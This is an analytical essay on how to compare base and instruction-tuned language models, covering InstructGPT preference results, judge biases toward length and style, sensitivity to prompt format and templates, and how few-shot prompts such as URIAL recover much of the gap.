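The claim that people preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 is based on the smaller model beating the shared reference more often than the larger one did. Ouyang and colleagues charted the win rates without printing the values, and they gave no head-to-head result for the two models. They report that the 1.3B model also did better than few-shot GPT-3.

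Win rates against a third model can point the wrong way, even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose that models A and B and a reference each answer ten prompts:

- On three prompts, B is best, A second and the reference last.
- On one prompt, A is best, the reference second and B last.
- On six prompts, the reference is best, B second and A last.

A beats the reference on four of the ten prompts and B on three, but B's answer is better than A's on nine.

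The team compared InstructGPT with the FLAN and T0 versions both directly and through the shared reference, which allows a rough test of the indirect comparison. A common way to combine win rates is to multiply the odds. InstructGPT beat the reference at odds of 2.76 to 1, and the reference beat the FLAN version at 2.36 to 1, so InstructGPT should beat the FLAN version at 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time. The direct result was 78%. For the T0 version, the prediction is 88% and the direct result was 79%. The indirect comparison predicted the right winner in both cases but overstated the margin.

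*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when language models were the judges, rankings based on win rates against one fixed opponent depended heavily on the choice of opponent. The inconsistencies grew as the models being compared became closer in strength.

The gap between the 1.3B InstructGPT and the 175B GPT-3 was probably large enough for InstructGPT's higher ranking to be right, but the published results don't give a reliable estimate of the margin. Ouyang and colleagues write that every size of InstructGPT greatly outperformed the GPT-3 models, even when the labelers had produced no training data. The 1–7 ratings, which don't depend on a comparison model, followed largely the same pattern.

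*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) used the same chart to estimate how much extra pretraining each improvement was worth. It estimated that the few-shot text helped GPT-3 more than making the model 130 times larger. The paper calls the preference measure overly optimistic because reinforcement learning had optimized for it directly. It also warns that such ratios can be large merely because extra pretraining does little to raise the score, which seems to be the case here. A GPT-3 model that continues the prompt instead of answering it will lose to an assistant whether it has 1.3 billion parameters or 175 billion. The preference for the small InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3 may therefore reflect plain GPT-3's poor performance at every size as much as InstructGPT's quality.

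### Whose prompts and whose preferences

To be fairer to GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These prompts often set up a pattern to continue, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." The results did not change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. They left out the few-shot version of GPT-3 because customers had already designed these prompts to work well with GPT-3.

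This makes the preference for InstructGPT more robust but harder to interpret as a measure of instruction following. GPT-3 can add a third name to a list without recognizing a request. If labelers still preferred InstructGPT on such prompts, they must have also liked something about its answers besides instruction following.

Labelers also recorded whether each output attempted the right task and whether it met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. The paper again gives these results as a chart and, in its main analysis, pools the three model sizes. About a quarter of the prompts used for the reward model contained an explicit constraint. The team also noticed that InstructGPT got worse when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or asked for an exact number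 of sentences.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

Most of the judges had also supplied training data, which could have biased the results, but two checks showed that InstructGPT hadn't just learned the quirks of a few people. First, the team hired labelers from the same vendors who had supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original judges. Second, the team divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

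All the labelers worked under similar guidance, however. In borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told them to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so "preferred" meant something close to "more like a good assistant". The labelers also had to guess what each customer wanted, since they saw only the prompt, and usually only one labeler judged each comparison.

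### Lower scores on standard tests

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at some academic tasks, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. To counter it, they also trained the model to predict the next token in GPT-3's original training text, using eight examples of that text for each answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning. They call the models trained with this mixture InstructGPT.

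The table gives zero-shot scores. HellaSwag is scored by accuracy, translation by BLEU, and SQuAD and DROP by word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. This version of SQuAD includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer, and DROP has questions that require steps such as counting or comparing numbers in a passage.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | Reinforcement learning without the mixture, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
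|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

The mixture more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag and recovered most of the losses on SQuAD and translation, with little effect on labelers' preferences. Increasing β instead, to keep the model closer to its starting point, didn't fix the problem in tests on the 1.3B model, even with a hundredfold increase.

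The DROP score barely recovered. Most of that loss doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning, because the model tuned on demonstrations alone scored only 15.8. The model also seems to have kept the ability. When the prompt included solved examples, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3, and both scored about 70 on SQuAD. A plausible explanation is that, without examples, InstructGPT answered in a form that overlapped poorly with the short reference answers.

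People preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175B GPT-3, but there is no sign that the smaller model knew more. It scored far below GPT-3 on all four tests (last column) and trailed by smaller margins on the study's other zero-shot tests of sentiment, inference, coreference and conversational question answering. It did better on summarization and, with some prompts, on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The paper prints identical scores for its two summarization datasets, so at least one set is probably an error.

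Individual outputs show that an answer can be clearly preferable and still not very good. One labeler asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The 175B GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe. The 175B InstructGPT also wrote the next step, but then listed the ingredients, with several invented quantities. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and suggested possible reasons.

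### Judges' taste for length and style

In the evaluation instructions, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers that a helpful answer should not be overly long or rambling. But they didn't publish win rates adjusted for length, so readers can't tell how much length influenced the results. Later studies give some idea of how large the effects of length are.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning, after accounting for which model wrote it and the other features they measured. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% better odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. These effects are modest, since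 11% better odds means winning 52.6% of the time in an otherwise even contest.

Small effects can still reorder a ranking in which many models are close together. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking wasn't clearly a better measure of ability. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking. Clear formatting may make an answer better, and because the study is observational, it can't separate that effect from bias.

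Length mattered much more when answers were short. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% better odds of winning. That figure may be more relevant to InstructGPT, whose demonstrations were short. But InstructGPT's 85% win rate corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1, and at 44.6% per standard deviation, its answers would have to be nearly five standard deviations longer for length alone to produce those odds. The comparison is crude because it applies an estimate from French voters and modern chat models to English-language labelers and GPT-3, but it suggests that a preference for longer answers can't account for most of the result. The bias could even have favoured GPT-3, which often kept writing after it should have stopped.

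Many later comparisons of base and tuned models use language models as judges, and these seem to have stronger stylistic biases than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a length bias of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in human ones. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested seven model judges on data from Chatbot Arena, another voting website, and found that all of them differed significantly from people in how they weighed length and bold text. The differences were smallest for GPT-4.1, and the largest were mostly for much smaller models.

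Model judges can also mistake detail for correctness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested them on pairs of answers to questions about images. The judges chose the correct answer more than 65% of the time when the more informative-looking answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly more often than chance when it was wrong in half.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style biases ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and warns that these biases could penalize models trained on text with less markdown, the markup behind headings, bold type and bullet points. A base model is especially vulnerable because it hasn't been trained to format its answers for a reader. It could give a correct answer in plain prose and still lose to a tuned model whose answer looks more thorough but is no more accurate.

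## How much the result depends on the wording and format of the prompt

A model's score can move by many points when the prompt changes in ways a human reader would barely notice. Testers usually compute the zero-shot gap from a handful of prompts, and sometimes from only one for the base model. If another reasonable prompt would have changed the base model's score by ten points, a five-point gap is weak evidence that tuning helped.

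### Changes that leave the meaning alone

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy changes when only the layout of the prompt changes. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the study kept the task description, solved examples and test items the same. It varied capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after labels such as "Answer", and the numbering of options. The spread is the difference between the best and worst accuracy across ten randomly chosen layouts. The median spread was 7.5 points, and testing more layouts could have widened it but not narrowed it.

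Some single changes had enormous effects on accuracy:

| Change to the layout | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Label two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Write "comment" and "answer" in small letters instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

Sclar and colleagues picked these cases because the effects were large. When they made single changes at random, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by at least five points under rank classification, and 24% did when the output had to begin with the exact expected answer.

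Larger models and tuned models were still sensitive to prompt format. Spreads were substantial for Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and for both Falcon-7B and its tuned version. In a larger search over 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, a tuned OpenAI model. That difference can't be attributed to tuning, because the two models have little in common and the team had to score GPT-3.5 on its written answers.

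The layout can also change which of two models scores higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so testing on more items wouldn't have exposed the problem.

All of these prompts contained one or five solved examples. Zero-shot spreads may well be wider. Wei and colleagues found that, for every type of task, FLAN's scores varied less across templates when the prompt included examples.

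### Where the sensitivity comes from

Wording matters partly because a model divides its probability among all the ways of phrasing an answer. In an invented example, a base model reads a favourable film review followed by "Is this review positive?" It gives 12% to "Yes", 10% to "Yeah", 10% to "Definitely" and 8% to "It is", which makes 40% for a positive answer. It gives 15% to "No" and 5% to "Not really", and the remaining 40% goes to text that doesn't answer the question. A tester who compares only "yes" with "no" records "no" and marks the model wrong. If the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no:" instead, most of the probability on "Yeah" and "Definitely" may move to "Yes". That would change the recorded answer to "yes", although the model favoured a positive answer both times. Wei and colleagues added the OPTIONS list to FLAN's prompts to avoid this problem.

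The base model's training text also matters, because next-token prediction works best on prompts that look like documents the model has seen. An instruction in an unusual layout gives the model fewer cues about how to continue. GPT-3's developers wrote some of their prompts to resemble familiar documents. Wei and colleagues note that one prompt the developers tried for MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, imitated a school test with an answer key.

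But rarity can't explain everything. It is hard to see why "passage" without a colon should be more natural than "passage:", and Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. They also made two single changes to a layout in a row and checked whether accuracy kept moving in the same direction. It did about a third of the time, which is what chance would produce, so a tester can't find a good layout by improving a bad one step by step and has to try several.

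### Lettered options and full-text answers

For multiple-choice questions, the largest formatting decision is whether the prompt lists the options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, illustrates the two methods with a question about what Earth's core is mostly made of. The lettered prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters. The completion prompt contains only the question and "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities of the four words.

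People find the lettered version more natural, but it asks more of a base model, which has to connect each letter with the text beside it. GPT-3's developers introduced the completion version because it gave much better results. It has its own weaknesses. It can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and it needs a correction for answers that are probable whatever the question. One such correction scores each answer by

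log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:")

This rule measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so a common phrase gets no advantage. Gu and colleagues compared it with three other scoring rules on 15 base models, and the best one depended on the test. This rule was best for all 15 models on OpenbookQA, while dividing the log-probability by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag.

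They also collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For three base models there are scores from both methods with 25 solved examples in the prompt:

| Base model | Completion | Lettered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 18.4 |

Llama-3-8B is 11 points better than Llama-2-13B on the lettered scores but hardly better on the completion scores. Different testers produced the two columns, so other details may differ too, but the format is the most obvious reason for the change.

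Weaker base models need the completion version. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the OLMo 2 family of open models, follows the OLMES standard by testing each base model with both completions and answer letters and keeping the better score. In Gu and colleagues' own results on ARC-Challenge, that rule selected the completion version for four of seven base models, all with about 7 billion parameters. Mistral-7B is the same size but did better with letters, so parameter count alone doesn't determine which version gives the better score.

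Testing only with lettered questions will therefore probably overstate the gap for a weak base model, because some of the apparent gain from tuning would come from learning to answer with a letter. Using only the completion version could understate it, because that version can miss much of what a strong model knows.

### The spread beside the gap

FLAN's results show how the spread over prompts compares with the gap itself. Wei and colleagues gave the standard deviation of FLAN's score over the templates for each test. In this table, the last column divides the gap by that standard deviation:

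| Test | Gap | Standard deviation over templates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 35.6 | 1.3 | 27 |
| SST-2 | 41.6 | 1.7 | 24 |
| TriviaQA | 44.6 | 2.6 | 17 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| ARC-easy | 3.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| CB | 21.2 | 14.7 | 1.4 |
| RTE | 5.0 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| WNLI (inference) | 4.7 | 10.6 | 0.4 |

The first three gaps would remain whichever of FLAN's templates was used. On RTE, however, the gap is smaller than one standard deviation of the template scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, FLAN would score below its base model, LaMDA-PT, with about a quarter of such templates.

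Most of CB's 14.7-point standard deviation must come from the templates, because a sample as small as CB's 56 items would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points by chance.

Averaging over templates makes FLAN's scores fairly reliable. With ten templates, the standard error of its CB average is about 4.6 points, much less than the 21-point gap between FLAN and LaMDA-PT. But Wei and colleagues tried LaMDA-PT with only one prompt per test, so we don't know how much its scores vary between prompts. If they varied as much as FLAN's do on RTE, the difference between the two models' scores, using one random prompt for each, would have a standard deviation of 11 points.

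*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* tested a different base model, GPT-3, on the ten RTE prompts used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the one prompt that was identical to its developers' published prompt. (The developers had reported 63.5%.) Its median score with the other nine, which were ordinary instructions, was about 6 points lower, at 53.0%, where guessing scores 50%. If LaMDA-PT lost as much when ordinary instructions replaced its own prompt, FLAN's lead on RTE under equal prompts would be about 11 points instead of 5.

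The middle half of those nine scores spanned only 1.3 points because GPT-3 did little better than guessing whatever the wording, so the narrow spread is not evidence of robustness.

### Tuning on more wordings

T0's developers also tested whether tuning on more varied prompts makes a model less sensitive to wording. They tuned versions of T0 on one prompt per dataset, an average of 5.7 and an average of 8.0, all for the same number of steps. They then ran each version on every prompt for the 11 held-out datasets and measured the median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the scores.

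With only one prompt per dataset, the range was not consistently narrower than the base model's. Increasing the number of prompts to an average of 5.7 per dataset raised the median on eight of the 11 datasets and narrowed the range on seven. Increasing it again to 8.0 raised the median on nine and narrowed the range on eight, even though the added prompts changed the task, for example by asking for a plausible question to fit a given answer.

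Adding datasets had a mixed effect on the median score and did not reliably narrow the range across prompts. Sanh and colleagues found that the range narrowed on only one of the five held-out inference tests when they increased the datasets from 39 to 49, and on two when they went from 49 to 55. They point out that a wider range isn't always bad. On ANLI, for instance, some prompts always did poorly, so the range grew when the others improved.

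### Instructions unlike those in training

A tuned model's score also depends on how closely the test instruction resembles its tuning data. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 new instructions for standard tests, written by 36 graduate students in language processing, and compared them with instructions from the models' own tuning data. They tested T0++, Flan-T5 (a group of T5 models tuned on an enlarged FLAN collection) and Alpaca (a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA base models).

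 The scores are averages over MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and three types of task from BIG-bench:

| Tuned model | Instructions from tuning data | New instructions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average loss in these results is 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives it as over five. The loss varied greatly by type of task. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2 points, probably because the students' instructions for ordinary exam questions closely resembled the familiar ones. On tasks with several categories, Alpaca-7B's score fell from 32.1 to 16.4.

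Sun and colleagues also tested Flan-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found no sign that the loss shrinks with size. They left open whether much larger models would do better.

In another experiment, the 11B Flan-T5 received a familiar instruction for the wrong task, but one that called for the same form of answer. On average over seven BIG-bench datasets, it did better with this instruction than with a correct one in unfamiliar words. Familiar wording may help mainly by prompting the right form of answer, even when it describes the wrong task.

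These experiments included no base models, so they show how T changes but not how the gap does. They suggest that developers who test a tuned model with instructions in the style of its tuning data will get a somewhat higher T than users who write their own.

### Whether models use the meaning of an instruction

A model that ignored its instructions completely would be perfectly robust to rewording. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested for this by writing more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Each combined the same two sentences with a different kind of text:

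- a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?"
- a misleading instruction for a related task, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases the other, or for an unrelated one, such as judging whether the text is sports news
- an irrelevant remark, such as advice about boiling bonito flakes
- nothing at all

The model was always scored on inference, with "yes" and "no" as the permitted answers, so a model that obeyed a misleading instruction should score badly.

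Without examples, every untuned model tested, including GPT-3, scored barely above chance on RTE. The 3B version of T0 scored well above chance, but did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The 11B version did practically as well with instructions for a related task as with proper ones. Only T0++ had clearly different scores across all the categories of instruction, and it still did surprisingly well when the instruction was wrong. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", affected performance much more than the meaning of the instruction did.

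A later experiment by Webson and colleagues showed that Webson and Pavlick were wrong to assume people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Each participant saw a single test item before any others, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. When the text between the two sentences was a remark about Middle English, people gave the correct inference answer 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. People also seem to judge by default whether one sentence follows from the other, so a model that does this under an irrelevant prompt isn't necessarily failing.

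Misleading instructions are the better test because they specify a task. People mostly followed them, while the older tuned models often did the inference task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its results varied a lot from one instruction to another.

Some of T0's 29-point gap on RTE therefore probably reflects a new default rather than a better grasp of the instruction. But inference may be an unusually strong default, and the experiments don't show how common such defaults are on other tasks.

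### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They first scored multiple-choice answers by rank classification. Then they had the models write their answers and asked another language model whether each one matched the correct answer.

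On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, a tuned Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under rank classification, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Guessing scores about 25% on this test, so with the worst template, rank classification gave a chance-level score to a model that could answer most of the questions correctly.

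Model rankings also became more stable, with the average correlation between the rankings under two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models on ARC-Challenge, where 1 means an identical order. A judge isn't always necessary, because on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, 12 for each of 50 questions. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, which Hua and colleagues see as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. The average score can stay almost constant even when many individual answers change, because changes in opposite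 directions offset each other.

These results fit the finding by Sclar and colleagues that large effects were about twice as common with exact matching as with rank classification. They don't show how sensitive base models are, because Hua and colleagues tested none. A judge can accept a correct answer in unexpected words, but if the format determines whether a base model answers at all, better scoring won't remove that sensitivity.

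### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would run the base and instruction-tuned models on the same prompt templates, including plain instructions, text to complete and, for multiple-choice questions, both lettered and full-text answers. Some of the instructions would come from people who haven't seen the tuning data.

The tester should then report each model's median and best scores. The difference between the medians on the plain instructions estimates how much tuning helps a user who doesn't work on the prompt. The difference between the best scores estimates how much of the gap remains when both models have a good prompt. The tester should choose the best template on separate development items, so that a lucky result on the test doesn't count as a better prompt.

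A fair comparison also tries the same number of prompt templates on both models. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten templates scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With FLAN's standard deviation on RTE, that is 12 points, more than twice the published gap. Comparing a tuned model's best score from ten templates with its base model's score from one could therefore show a large gap even if tuning had no effect.

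Finally, the tester should extract and score both models' answers in the same way, using the same rule for where an answer ends and the same list of permitted answers or the same judge. Ranking options for the base model but judging written answers for the tuned one would add the effect of the scoring method to the gap. For Gemma-2-9B under its worst template, that effect was about 65 points.

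## How much of the gap examples and other light changes recover

Better wording can raise a base model's score, but adding solved examples to the prompt usually raises it more. The score with examples doesn't show how well the model follows an instruction alone, although it helps explain the zero-shot gap. A few examples don't change the model's weights and contain little information about the task, so most of the improvement probably comes from abilities the base model already had.

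### FLAN's base model with examples

Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with examples as well as without. They chose from one, three, five or ten examples and used the largest number that fitted into 1,024 tokens. In this table, the share closed is LaMDA-PT's gain from the examples divided by the zero-shot gap:

| Test | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Share closed | FLAN, few-shot |
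|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 147% | 20.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 100% | 57.2 |
| SST-2 | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 99% | 94.4 |
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 94% | 33.9 |
| SQuAD | 11.1 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 80% | 40.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 67% | 67.5 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 34.9 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 65% | 73.5 |
| IMDB | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 37% | 94.8 |
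| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 33% | 93.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | −7% | 44.2 |

FLAN's scores are averages over templates. The TriviaQA figures are for the full development set, while those given earlier were for its Wikipedia subset.

On SST-2, five examples raised LaMDA-PT from chance to within 0.3 points of FLAN. Five film reviews are too few to teach a model to recognize praise, but they show that a label follows each review and which words serve as labels. In translation, examples also closed at least 88% of the gap in all six directions that Wei and colleagues tested, and in three of them few-shot LaMDA-PT beat zero-shot FLAN. LaMDA-PT could evidently translate, but the zero-shot prompts used for GPT-3 often failed to elicit a translation from it.

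The share of the gap closed can overstate how much ability the examples brought out. On QQP, LaMDA-PT started below chance, so about 15 of the 24 points it gained only brought it up to chance, probably by removing a bias towards the wrong label.

Examples can close less of the gap when inputs are long. They closed 37% of it on IMDB and 99% on SST-2, although both tests ask whether a film review is positive. This may be because only one IMDB review fitted into the prompt, and one example can't show both labels. On Yelp, which also has long reviews, three examples fitted and also closed 37% of the gap.

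On ANLI, adding examples lowered LaMDA-PT's score by 0.6 points, which is well within the margin of error, since the test has 1,000 items and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With either prompt, LaMDA-PT scored only slightly above the guessing rate of 33.3%. The difficulty seems to lie in the inferences themselves, and seeing the answer format doesn't help with that. LaMDA-PT did much better on SNLI, an easier inference test based on photo captions, where it scored 54.7% with examples, compared with 43.0% for zero-shot FLAN.

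Difficulty doesn't explain every case. CosmosQA is a reading test that often requires common sense, with four options per question. LaMDA-PT scored 33.8% on it with examples, while FLAN scored 58.4% without any. FLAN's prompts listed the possible answers, which may explain part of the difference, but tuning may also have helped in a way that a few examples can't.

FLAN also benefits from examples, so a fair few-shot comparison gives them to both models. Across the table's ten rows, the median gap falls from about 19 points when neither model has examples to about 4 when both do.

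### A prompt designed for base models

Examples show a base model how to start an answer but may not make it stop. The evaluation method in *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) deals with both starting and stopping. The usual instruction for a mathematics test asks the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. *BOSE* replaces this with a "light-instruction prompt", which consists of a few solved problems followed by the new one. Each problem begins with "Problem:", and each solution begins with "let's think step by step" and ends with a boxed answer.

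The evaluation program stops the model when it writes "Problem:" again. Otherwise, a base model may invent and solve another problem, and a marking program that takes the last number in the output would grade the answer to that problem instead. For multiple-choice questions, Luan and colleagues removed the lettered list and compared the probabilities of the full answers, much as in the completion prompts described earlier.

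They tested the method on checkpoints, or saved versions, of their own base models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. A model should improve as pretraining continues, so a good test should usually give later checkpoints higher scores. Luan and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

The measure compares a model's checkpoints in pairs. It is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and 0 if it scores higher as often as lower. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the new method raised the measure from 0.423 to 0.552 for the 1B model and from 0.566 to 0.648 for the 2B model. For the 1B model, this means the later checkpoint scored higher in 78% of pairs, up from 71%.

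The method made scores steadier in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but less steady on Minerva Math at both sizes. Luan and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may be too hard for models this small. Rank correlation measures only the order of the scores, so these results don't show how much of the gap the method closed. But they suggest that ordinary instructions make a base model's B a noisy measure of its ability, especially early in training.

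### URIAL

The tests described so far have short or checkable answers. For open-ended requests, Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt called URIAL, which they placed before every request. It opens with a system text that describes the conversation and how a helpful, polite and honest assistant should behave. Three example requests with answers follow: a question about types of renewable energy, a request to play a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The last answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice instead.

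Lin and colleagues "restyled" the answers to resemble ChatGPT's. Each answer restates the question in an engaging way, gives a numbered list of points where appropriate, and ends with a short summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long. A user would still type only an instruction, but the model receives solved examples with it, so URIAL isn't strictly zero-shot.

The test used 1,000 requests. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary ones from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. The table gives helpfulness and the average of all six ratings. The tuned models are the developers' own versions:

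| Base model | Rating | Zero-shot | URIAL | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | Average | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpfulness | – | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Mistral-7B | Average | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | Helpfulness | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| Llama-2-70B | Average | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL closed 91% of the gap in average score for Llama-2-7B and slightly more than all of it for Llama-2-70B. Nearly a third of Llama-2-7B's gain came from safety, where its rating rose from 1.57 to 4.29, probably partly because of the example about the stolen money.

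The style of the examples mattered a lot. Llama-2-7B's helpfulness rating rose from 3.05 to only 3.32 with plainly written examples, compared with 4.22 with URIAL. The rating was 3.98 when Lin and colleagues searched a collection of 800,000 requests for similar ones and used them, with their answers, as examples.

Plain examples also show that an answer should follow the request, so much of URIAL's advantage over them must come from how its answers are written. Answers averaged 87 words with plain examples and 200 with URIAL. Model judges tend to favour long, well-formatted answers, which could have inflated the ratings of both URIAL and the tuned models. People who compared pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time.

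### What token agreement shows

Lin and colleagues chose this style after the comparison of next-token predictions described earlier. In that comparison, Llama-2-7B and its tuned version had the same most likely token at 77.7% of positions. At another 14.5%, the tuned model's top token ranked second or third in the base model. At the remaining positions, about 8%, it ranked lower, and the base model would have been unlikely to produce it. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results.

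The tokens that differed most were often opening or connecting words, such as "Here" and "However", or parts of refusals and disclaimers. Factual words usually didn't differ. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the base model's most likely tokens included the breed's name and details of its size.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning mostly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. But 8% of a 200-token answer is 16 tokens, and a few of those can decide what the rest of the answer says. The base model was also continuing text that the tuned model had started. Hewitt and colleagues also object, by analogy, that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which 5% to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

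URIAL is better evidence that the base model can answer requests, because there it has to write the whole answer itself.

### URIAL on more models

Lin and colleagues tested three base models on their own mixture of questions. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, an established test that asks a question and then a follow-up. GPT-4 marks each answer out of ten.

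| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
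| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned model on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested. On average, it scored 0.8 points lower than the tuned models on the first answer and 2.0 points lower on the follow-up.

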